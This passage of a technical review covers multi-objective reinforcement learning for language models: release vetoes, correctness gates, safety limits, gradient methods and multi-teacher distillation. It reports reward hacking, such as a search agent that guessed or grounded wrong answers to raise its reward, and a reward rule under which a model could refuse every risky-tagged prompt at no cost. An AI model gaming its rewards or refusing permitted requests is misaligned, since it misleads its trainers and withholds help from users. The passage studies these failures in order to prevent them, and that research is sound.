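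A week later, the version of GPT-6.2 that OpenAI made for everyday ChatGPT conversations also improved on some measures and fell on others. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it hallucinated less and resisted jailbreaks better, but refused legitimate requests slightly more often. On a test of harmful prompts that combine text and images, it beat GPT-6 Sol in every category except extremism, where it scored slightly lower.

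Some complaints after the launch concerned qualities that are harder to score. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes mostly negative feedback, including Mowshowitz's own complaint that the model struggles to work out what the user wants. This evidence is anecdotal, and neither he nor Altman measures a decline from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had named personality as a possible reason to block a launch, but Altman's remark suggests that the company can still release a model whose personality falls short of what it wants.

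### Vetoes and judgement

If a decline in any one measure could block a release, developers could not explain away a bad result. But this rule would also block most good updates unless the tests were very large. At 5,350 items per measure, 20 measures need about 107,000 items, and each new measure increases the number of items needed for all the others. Developers under pressure to release would have a reason to drop measures, and any decline in those qualities would then go unseen. A rule that allowed no decline at all would also prevent sensible trades, such as the slight loss of performance that DeepSeek accepted to stop its model from mixing languages.

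A developer can get around a veto by repeating a failed non-inferiority test on fresh items until the model passes. A model that has fallen by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. The developer should therefore decide in advance how many retests to allow and combine the results instead of keeping the best one.

People using judgement can consider things that a margin leaves out, such as how serious the failures are or whether users can work around them, but they can also excuse any fall. OpenAI relied on judgement when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and, later, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The second decision looks much better than the first, yet both depended on how much weight a few people gave to conflicting evidence. Schultzberg and colleagues say that such reasoning is seldom transparent in technology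 companies and often varies substantially between teams in large organisations.

Their framework allows a compromise: the company makes a few metrics compulsory and leaves the rest to each team. A language-model developer could likewise require every release to pass tests on perhaps five qualities where a loss would do serious harm, such as honesty about completed work. For a sound model to pass all five at least 90% of the time, each test would need 98% power, which takes about 4,100 items at the same flip rate and margin. A significant fall on any other measure would not block the release, but someone would have to find out whether it was real and give a written reason for accepting it. People could still give bad reasons, but they would have to defend them against the written record at the next release.

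## Reward rules that protect an objective during training

A required test can block the release of a bad model, but only after training has produced it. Developers can also try to prevent the regression by changing how they combine the rewards. The simplest change is to give more weight to the objective they want to protect.

### What weights cannot do

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, with these invented scores:

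| Response | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate but very long | 1 | 0 |
| Short but wrong | 0 | 1 |
| A compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the first response scores w and the second scores 1 − w. The compromise scores 0.45 whatever w is. At least one of w and 1 − w is always 0.5 or more, so the compromise never wins. Changing the weights only changes which of the other two responses the model learns to give.

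A model that gives each extreme response half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is higher than the compromise scores. Anyone comparing averages would prefer this model, although every response it gives fails completely on one objective.

The Pareto front is the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are a poor fit for language models because a weighted sum can't reach the parts of this front that curve inward. Their argument is stronger for single responses than for averages, because a policy that can mix responses freely can reach averages such as 0.5 on each of two objectives.

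Scoring each response by its weakest objective would favor the compromise, since 0.45 is higher than 0. Tchebycheff scalarization similarly concentrates on the largest shortfall. In a run by Lu and Jiang on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a smooth version reached a final accuracy of 0.44 on MATH-500, compared with an average of about 0.36 for the equally weighted sum. Accuracy still ended at least 0.10 below its peak.

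Lowering an objective's weight can also have little effect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over 4,000 tokens by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

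They say this happens because a model can learn to shorten its answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. GRPO adds another reason. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length weight, as it cancelled the coefficient in Wang's ALFWorld experiment.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

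A *conditioned reward* pays for one objective only if the response does well enough on another. In the mathematics experiment, the conditioned length reward is 1 if the answer is correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Response | Plain sum | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
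| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum gives a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same score. With the conditioned reward, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, whatever positive weight the developer gives to length.

This also changes the covariance law's prediction. If a share p of the responses to a prompt are correct, the covariance between correctness and the conditioned total is the average total multiplied by 1 − p. This is never negative, so a small enough idealised update can't lower correctness on that prompt. Correctness could still fall through effects the law leaves out, such as a habit of brevity carrying over from easy problems to hard ones.

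The table shows how conditioning changed the AIME results of Liu and colleagues.

| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, making this the only trained version that beat the untrained model. But it also raised the share of answers that exceeded the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The accuracy gain is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems, but the average over all five test sets also rose, from 68.9% to 70.3%. Under GRPO, that average stayed at 68.3% because small losses on three other sets cancelled the gain on AIME.

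Correctness also dipped only slightly early in training. The length weight began to work as intended, so lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers.

Conditioning one reward on correctness does not stop another reward from competing with correctness. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test. They then added a reward for running without an error, which a program could earn even if its output was wrong. The table shows what this addition changed under GDPO.

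| Problem set | Test cases passed | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

Programs crashed less often, but the share of test cases passed fell on all four sets. The new reward may not be the cause, because adding it under GRPO raised that share on three of the four. A developer who wanted to rule out the new reward as the cause could make it conditional too.

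### Verma's search agent

A *correctness gate* extends the idea to several secondary rewards at once and can open gradually. The most detailed account of one comes from Verma's work on his Wikipedia search agent. Training on answer quality alone had reached a plateau, and he found that the agent improved its score by guessing better instead of searching better. He therefore added four terms for its behaviour:

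| Component | Effect on reward | Calculated from | Intended to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Positive | Overlap between the answer and the reference | Wrong answers |
| Grounding | Positive | Overlap between the answer and retrieved passages | Answering from memory |
| Cost | Negative | Number of searches or turns | Excessive searching |
| Redundancy | Negative | Similarity between queries | Repeated searches |
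| Action validity | Negative | Malformed tool calls | Broken formatting |

The first version of the reward was a weighted sum, so the agent could earn credit on the behavioural terms even when its answer was wrong. For example, a wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage would score well on grounding.

| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
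| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding was improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding reached about 88%, with about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses became too long and hit the limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

At step 1,000, the training score and grounding both looked good, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference had fallen by about seven points. Verma writes that reward and accuracy separated at step 1,302, but the drop in exact matches already appears in his table about 300 steps earlier.

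The second collapse shows that the length limit wasn't the only problem. He takes it as proof that the reward's structure was at fault, but proving that would take a run that changed only the structure.

His remedy multiplies the behavioural terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (grounding − penalties), where g(F1) = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

Each behavioural term also has a weight, omitted here. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Three invented responses show the effect:

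| Response | F1 | Behavioural total | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

The best answer comes last under the plain sum and first under the gate. Verma claims that the gate removes the opportunity to trade correctness for behaviour, but this is true only of answers with an F1 of zero, like C. Good behaviour can still make up for lower correctness in a partly correct answer. B, for example, would rank above A if B's behavioural total were higher than about 1.

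Gating penalties also has a drawback. Redundant searches and malformed calls lower the reward for a correct answer but not for a completely wrong one. The weights therefore still matter, because a perfect answer would score less than a completely wrong one if the behavioural total fell below about −1.37.

Verma prefers a smooth gate to an on/off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. This reason doesn't apply to GRPO and similar algorithms, which never differentiate the reward. His better reason is that a smooth gate still gives an almost correct answer some credit for good behaviour.

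He reports that the reward hacking stopped once he added the gate. His ablations also suggest that the behavioural terms were worth keeping. Training on F1 alone collapsed, while training on several rewards did not, and without behavioural rewards the agent made excessive tool calls. These results come from one author's runs on one or a few GPUs, and he describes parts of the ablation evidence as partial or still open. The successful v5 run also used a technique to keep the output varied, so its success can't be credited to the gate alone.

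### A smaller bonus, and what happens when every answer is wrong

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, use a stricter gate in another search agent, whose search engine was sensitive to wording. They wanted the agent to keep rewording its queries, so they paid for tool calls:

bonus = min(0.005 × number of calls, 0.15) × answer reward

An AI judge rates each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the rating. The bonus can add at most 15%, which is too little to raise an answer's reward above that of an answer with a higher rating. An answer rated 0.75 with 30 calls gets about 0.78, while one rated 1 with no calls gets 0.90. Verma's formula has no such cap. Nong and colleagues also leave their penalties for bad formatting and repetition outside the gate, so the penalties still apply to wrong answers.

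The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8% on one benchmark, and by two to four points on two others. The training also gave the model a longer context and removed old search results from that context, so the gains can't be attributed to the gate alone. The gate can't stop the bonus from dominating when every answer in a group gets the same non-zero rating. Apart from penalties, their rewards then differ only because of the number of calls, and normalising within the group magnifies that small difference.

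Gates also fail when the model almost never succeeds. If every answer in a group has an F1 of zero, every reward under Verma's formula is zero and the group provides no training signal. A group of 16 answers has about an 85% chance of containing no success if the model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. An ungated formatting reward could still teach the model to produce valid tool calls, which it may need before it can get anything right. Verma's failed GDPO run with correctness-dependent rewards may be an example of this failure, although it also ran out of memory.

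To avoid this, Verma recommends first fine-tuning the model on examples, then giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and adding the gate only when the model starts to exploit the secondary rewards.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A gate suits objectives with a clear order of priority. With helpfulness and safety, a developer may instead want the most helpful model that stays below some level of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) treats this as constrained optimisation, using a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Training maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit d:

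maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The algorithm turns the limit into a weight that changes during training. It maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. In its simplest form, the update to λ is:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and drops once the model falls below it. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful responses, λ starts at 1 and the step size α is 10. If 12% of the model's responses are harmful, λ rises to 1.7. If the next measurement is 7%, λ rises to 1.9, and if the following one is 3%, it drops back to 1.7. The weight on harm keeps rising until the model meets the limit, whereas with a fixed weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness could offset any amount of harm.

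The limit applies to an average, so it can hide a bad slice. Suppose a model answers 900 ordinary prompts and 100 medical ones, and the limit is again 5%:

| Prompts | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 900 | 44 (4.9%) | 9 (1%) |
| Medical, 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 49 (4.9%) | 49 (4.9%) |

Harm on medical prompts has risen eightfold, but the model still stays within the limit, so the penalty weight λ keeps falling. If harm is scored on a graded scale, very safe answers to harmless prompts can offset dangerous answers to other prompts.

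A developer could give medical prompts their own limit and multiplier, but the measured rate would be noisy. In a batch of 512 prompts, about 51 would be medical. With one response each and a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the multiplier would often change because of chance.

Later work has kept parts of this approach. According to Lu and Jiang, CA-NPG and a related method by Kim and colleagues, both from 2025, try to improve all objectives under limits on safety or KL divergence. In 2026, Lu and Jiang tested a Lagrangian method on mathematics rather than safety. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, it matched the Tchebycheff method's accuracy of 0.44, but both methods lost at least 0.10 from their peaks. They note that the multiplier can become unstable when the problem isn't convex, as is normal for language models.

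### Controllers that watch for trouble

COVER, the method proposed by Lu and Jiang, also adjusts weights automatically, but it acts on a warning sign instead of a breached limit. After each batch, it measures how strongly each objective's reward varies with the advantages used in the update. It then takes four steps:

1. Average this covariance with earlier batches to reduce noise.
2. Calculate the shortfall, which is the target minus the average, or zero if the average meets the target.
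3. Add the shortfall, multiplied by a learning rate, to the logarithm of that objective's weight.
4. Use the new weight in the next update.

The shortfall is never negative, so a weight can rise but not fall. A positive target lets the controller raise a weight before the covariance turns negative.

Lu and Jiang tried several targets for accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, using three runs for each setting:

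| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

The best setting recovered just over 40% of the gap between joint training and training on accuracy alone, which ended at 0.535. But it lowered the conciseness score from 0.959 to 0.859.

Covariance during training was usually between 0.05 and 0.16. With targets of 0.20 or more, the average never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With the highest target, 0.40, that weight reached 74% of the total. With targets this high, COVER works much like a schedule of rising weights, so it is unclear whether measuring the covariance helped or whether any schedule that favoured accuracy more strongly over time would have done as well.

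In programming, COVER also reduced the drop in the share of programs passing their tests from 0.141 to 0.090. But it did not prevent the collapse in coverage on XSum. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop and ended above equal weights. Lu and Jiang conclude that COVER works best when an objective declines gradually, which gives the controller time to respond.

COVER sometimes acts when nothing is wrong, because a low covariance can also mean that an objective has levelled off. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy weight on 77% of steps. This did little harm. Accuracy ended at 0.830, compared with 0.848 under equal weights.

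Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, address a different gap. When they trained a vision-language model (one that handles images as well as text) only on reasoning, it lost 7% on a perception task that had no reward. Their method, RECAP, mixes data for general abilities back into training and adjusts the weight of each objective. The priority of an objective is c + i, where:

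- c is its average loss in the previous window of training steps divided by its average loss in the current window.
- i measures how much the loss has been fluctuating.

The weights come from a softmax of these priorities, which turns them into positive numbers with an average of 1. Because c is above 1 for an improving objective, about 1 for one that has levelled off and below 1 for one that is getting worse, the formula can reduce the weight of a worsening objective. If a loss jumps from 0.5 to 1.0 between windows, c is 0.5 and i is about 0.24, which gives a priority of about 0.74. An objective that has levelled off without fluctuating has a priority of 1. At the default temperature of 5, the worsening objective gets about 5% less weight than the level one.

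RECAP improved performance on the perception task by 2% over the original model. It differs from reasoning-only training in both the data and the weights, but the example suggests that the weights change very little. Restoring the missing data may explain most of the difference in results between the two methods.

### Changing the gradients

Instead of adjusting rewards, a developer can calculate a separate gradient for each objective and control how they combine. PCGrad, introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2020, uses projection on both gradients when they conflict. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients and their dot product g₁·g₂ is negative, then:

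new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

The rule for g₂ is the same with g₁ and g₂ swapped, and the update is the sum of the new gradients. If one objective has priority, you can project only the other objective's gradient.

In an invented model with two parameters, the correctness gradient is (1, 0) and the brevity gradient is (−2, 1). The last two columns give the first-order change in each objective for a step of size 1.

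| Rule | Update | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 1) | −1 | +3 |
| Project both | (0.2, 1.4) | +0.2 | +1 |
| Project brevity only | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |

Projecting both gradients turns a loss of correctness into a small gain. Giving correctness priority preserves its full gain, but brevity gets worse.

Projection does nothing when the gradients don't conflict, and they seldom did in the language-model experiments described earlier. ORPG, the method of Fang and colleagues, therefore also changes how compatible gradients combine. In a plain sum, a gradient nine times as long as the other has nine times the influence. ORPG shifts the sum toward a version in which the longer gradient has only three times the influence, the square root of nine. The shift is larger when the gradients point in similar directions, up to a quarter of the way at the default setting. ORPG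 then rescales the result to the length of the original sum. When gradients conflict, it uses one of the two projections in the table.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on helpfulness and safety. They scored the two objectives separately, as *Safe RLHF* does, but did not use its limit. Each version combined the two gradients differently. Higher scores are better.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
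|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| Projection only | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Full ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The first two versions recorded no conflicts, so projection never took effect and the difference between them is noise. Rebalancing accounts for most of the gain. The result needs replication, since the same two scoring models were used for both training rewards and evaluation. The helpfulness score had a standard deviation of only 0.0004 across three training runs of full ORPG, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum. This difference is puzzling because the rule changes the update so little.

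In mathematics, the same comparison points to a correctness rule as the more likely source of the gain.

| Training | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| Full ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

The plain sum already achieved about 90% of ORPG's advantage over GRPO. It differed from GRPO by computing a separate gradient for each reward and by comparing lengths only among correct answers. Fang and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes, but the second directly removes the incentive for short wrong answers, as a conditioned reward does.

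The protection had a cost when answers had to be brief. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, ORPG scored 47.0% and GRPO 51.1%.

Research on supervised learning gives another reason to test a plain sum first. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) and *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) found that well-tuned plain sums often matched specialised methods. These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers determine what it learns from next. Still, two other gradient methods that Fang and colleagues tested on helpfulness and safety, CAGrad and Aligned-MTL, scored slightly below the plain sum. In the mathematics runs by Lu and Jiang, accuracy under a gradient method called MGDA fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest fall of any method on that model.

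### Costs and assumptions

Every one of these rules needs a reward or cost for the quality it protects. They differ in what else they need.

| Rule | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Larger weight | Several runs to find a good value | The model responds to the weight |
| Conditioned reward or gate | Almost none | One objective comes first, and the model sometimes achieves it |
| Limit on average cost | A cost measure and a multiplier to tune | The average represents the cases that matter |
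| COVER | Negligible computation, plus tuning the targets | The decline is gradual and shows in the covariance |
| PCGrad or ORPG | A full gradient for each objective, and memory to hold them | The way gradients combine causes the loss |

ORPG's mathematics run took 175 GPU-hours on H200 processors. Updating the model took about 60% of that time, but the figures don't show how much of this was spent calculating the second gradient. Fang and colleagues have tested the rule with only two objectives. Extending it to more would require a new way to handle cases where some gradients are compatible and others conflict.

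When correctness has clear priority and the model already gets some answers right, a conditioned reward is the easiest rule to try. It would be a poor choice when the objectives are helpfulness and safety, because a response that refuses a dangerous request should earn credit for safety even though it doesn't do what the user asked.

Sometimes a limit on turns, rather than the reward, holds an agent back. Verma blamed his agent for failing questions that needed several searches until he noticed that it was running out of turns. Allowing four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 points.

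## Separate reward models, specialists and distillation

The rules in the previous section all act on one model during training. A developer can also use separate networks to score answers, or separate models to write them.

| What is separate | How it works | What the objectives still share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | A different network scores each objective | The model in training and its updates |
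| Reward heads | One network reads the answer, and a different output scores each objective | The same, plus most of the scoring network |
| Value estimators | A different network predicts each reward partway through the answer | The model in training and its updates |
| Specialist models | A different model learns each domain | Nothing, until the developer combines them |

GRPO has no value estimator, but some other algorithms use one to calculate advantages. *Safe RLHF*, which puts a limit on harm, trains one estimator for helpfulness and another for harm, but the two resulting advantages still go into a single update.

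### Two reward models and a switch

For Meta's Llama 2 chatbots, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023, *Llama 2*) trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one reward model to judge both well. Training still needed one number per response. They used the safety score if they had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

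Four invented responses show what the rule can hide:

| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Tagged as risky | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Between the first two rows, safety falls from 0.90 to 0.20 but the score stays the same. In the last row helpfulness doesn't count, so a model could learn to refuse every tagged prompt without lowering its score.

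The separate scores would reveal both problems, but only if the developer records them before the rule picks one. The rule requires a safety score for every response but doesn't require a helpfulness score on tagged prompts, so the developer may have to calculate the helpfulness score just for the log. Recording scores for individual responses, not only batch averages, also lets the developer compare slices later.

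*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, presents ArmoRM, which instead uses one language model with multiple heads. The model processes the prompt and response, and its final layer produces 19 scores for qualities such as correctness, verbosity and safety. A second, small network sets the weights according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about dangerous chemicals than in one about code. The result is still a weighted sum, but because the weights vary, totals for different prompts measure different things, and the average total can change just because the mix of prompts has changed.

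Developers have recently combined several kinds of scorer. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, lists three goals for general conversation: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on the specific task. The rewards come from fixed rules, reward models that output one number, and language models that write an evaluation. The rules are precise but cover little. The one-number models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, while the written evaluations resist exploitation better but vary more. The developers blend the three but give no weights when they describe the blend. They call correctness a prerequisite for the other goals but don't describe a gate to enforce it.

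GLM-5's reasoning stage trained the model on mathematics, science, code and tool use together. Each domain had its own judges, which marked an answer right or wrong. Scores split by domain show which domain is getting worse, but not which quality of the answers is declining. If mathematics answers became ruder, for example, no reward in that stage would change.

### Training together or in stages

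NVIDIA has published work on both approaches. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, code, safety, chat and tool use. The developers reason that training is less likely to damage one task while improving another when every update draws on the full mix. They found that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, though they give no figures in their account of this stage.

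Two more stages followed. The first covered software engineering, which was kept separate because its tasks ran slowly and needed long contexts, not to avoid interference between objectives. The second trained on human preferences.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a 30-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained mostly one domain at a time. After fine-tuning on examples, it went through seven stages:

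1. Instruction following, for about 180 steps.
2. Multiple-choice science questions, tool calling and structured output together, for about 70 steps.
3. Distillation from several teachers, for 40 to 50 steps.
4. Human preferences.
5. Long documents.
6. Competitive programming.
7. Software engineering.

Instruction-following training came first because it can lower scores on ArenaHard, a test meant to reflect human preferences. Preference training had a negligible effect on instruction following, so running it later could recover the lost ArenaHard scores. The developers combined three kinds of task in the second stage because they saw no losses from doing so and because the answers took similar amounts of time to generate and check.

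This ordering reduced interference but did not remove it. Yang and colleagues still saw noticeable fluctuations across benchmarks as the number of environments grew. Some training with automatically checked rewards shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. They also report that preference training could partly trade off against instruction following, which is hard to reconcile with calling its effect negligible. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model scored 83.1% after the first stage and 82.9% at the end, so any lasting loss was tiny.

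Comparing the two NVIDIA models doesn't show which approach is better. The staged model scores higher on IFBench (82.9% vs. 72.6%), while the jointly trained one is better at fixing software bugs (60.5% vs. 50.2%), and the models also differ in size, pretraining and data.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Open-MOPD*. They fine-tuned SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and from that starting point trained one model jointly on mathematics, code and instruction following, and a separate specialist for each. The starting model averaged 25.67 across the three domains, the joint model 28.96 and the specialists 32.35. The joint model trailed the specialists by 2.6 points in mathematics, 3.0 in code and 4.6 in instruction following.

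It had still improved in every domain since the start, so a developer comparing only before and after would have missed the shortfall. Keeping the specialists would avoid this, but running a separate model for every domain is expensive and requires a way to choose which model answers each request.

### Teaching one model from several specialists

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* combines the specialists in a single student model. The student learns from its own responses, and a teacher scores every token:

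1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples.
2. From that model, the developer trains a specialist for each domain, or picks the best checkpoint for each domain from an existing run.
3. The student writes a response to a prompt.
4. The teacher for that prompt's domain calculates how probable each token in the response is.
5. Each token receives its own advantage, and the update makes tokens with positive advantages more likely.

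The advantage of a token is:

advantage = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

Here p(teacher) and p(student) are the probabilities that the two models give the token, given everything before it. Three invented tokens show how it works:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |

This advantage, averaged over the student's own responses, is the negative KL divergence from student to teacher. Training therefore brings the student closer to the teacher, and the signal fades as the two become more similar. Distillation provides much more detailed feedback than GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

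The formula measures how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether its answers are correct. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that students were about equally accurate whether they trained on mathematics problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts or in none. The student seems to learn the teacher's way of reasoning more than its answers. Developers can add an ordinary reward for correct answers to the formula, as Xiaomi does for MiMo-V2-Flash.

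Yang and colleagues used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the fine-tuned model from before any reinforcement learning, and it helped restore what later training might have damaged. The second teacher was a version trained on human preferences, and the third came from the first two reinforcement-learning stages.

| Test | Start | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
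| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.9 | 92.0 (within 30 steps) | 91.0 (25 steps) |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts | 71.5 | 85.5 (52 steps) | 80.7 (160 steps) |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.0 (52 steps) | 71.2 (160 steps) |

The mathematics score returned to the teacher's level. But that run used only mathematics prompts, so it does not show that the student could recover this score while learning from the other two teachers. The step counts also make distillation look more efficient than it was because they exclude the teachers' training, and one teacher had already gone through preference training.

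GLM-5's developers used distillation as the final training stage because training on one objective after another can gradually weaken earlier abilities. They used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. Each prompt needed only one response because that response was compared with the teacher, not with a group of other responses. *GLM-5* describes the recovery of earlier abilities as swift but gives no scores from before and after the stage, so readers can't tell how much the model had lost or regained.

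According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers expanded the method to more than ten teachers. They compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student generated.

### A see-saw in the remedy

Xiaomi's developers proposed multi-teacher distillation partly as a remedy for the see-saw effect. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores for 12 tests, including the seven below. The mean in the last row covers all 12 tests and does not appear in the report.

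| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
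| Mean of all 12 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 74.0 |

Ten of the 12 scores rose, and the mean almost reached that of the best teachers. But creative writing fell by 3.9 points, which does not show in the mean. The report claims that the method preserves the peak performance of the strongest teacher in every domain, but the student scored below the best teacher on four tests, including BrowseComp, where the gap was 6.3 points.

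For creative writing, the best available teacher was the student's own starting version. The two are identical at first, so every advantage from this teacher is zero. The teacher can pull the student back only after other training has moved the student away, which may be why it didn't prevent the drop.

### Teachers affect more than their own domain

A mathematics teacher scores only mathematics prompts, but the resulting updates change parameters the student uses for all tasks. Li and colleagues tested how far this influence spreads, using 1.5-billion-parameter students and two teachers of the same size. Of the teachers, JustRL was better at mathematics, and Nemotron-1.5B was better at science and instruction following.

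With JustRL as the mathematics teacher, the researchers gradually increased its share of the prompts from half to 25 out of every 27. The student's scores in science, code and instruction following all fell toward JustRL's lower scores. A larger share for JustRL also means fewer science prompts from the better teacher, which weakens this evidence. Two other results show JustRL's effect more directly. The science score dropped by about 5% early in training, when JustRL was worse than the student. And when the researchers used the teachers one after the other, science training with Nemotron raised the science score, then mathematics training with JustRL brought it back down.

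They also swapped the teachers' roles. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of hard mathematics problems.

| Prompts for JustRL : Nemotron | JustRL teaches mathematics | Nemotron teaches mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 25 : 8 | 27.1% | 22.7% |
| 1 : 1 | 26.3% | 22.0% |
| 8 : 25 | 26.1% | 21.7% |

In the right-hand column, JustRL scored no mathematics prompts, yet mathematics scores improved slightly as JustRL's share grew. The gain is only one point, and the paper's table gives no margin of error. The columns differ by more than four points, so the choice of mathematics teacher mattered more than the mixture. Li and colleagues are right that routing does not confine a teacher's influence, but these results don't show that routing is ineffective.

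A teacher's influence spreads most when it shares a base model with the student. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student had a mathematics teacher from a different base model and a science teacher from its own. Sending more prompts to the mathematics teacher made the student worse on all four mathematics tests. The science teacher was also very good at mathematics, and the student learned more mathematics from it than from the mathematics teacher.

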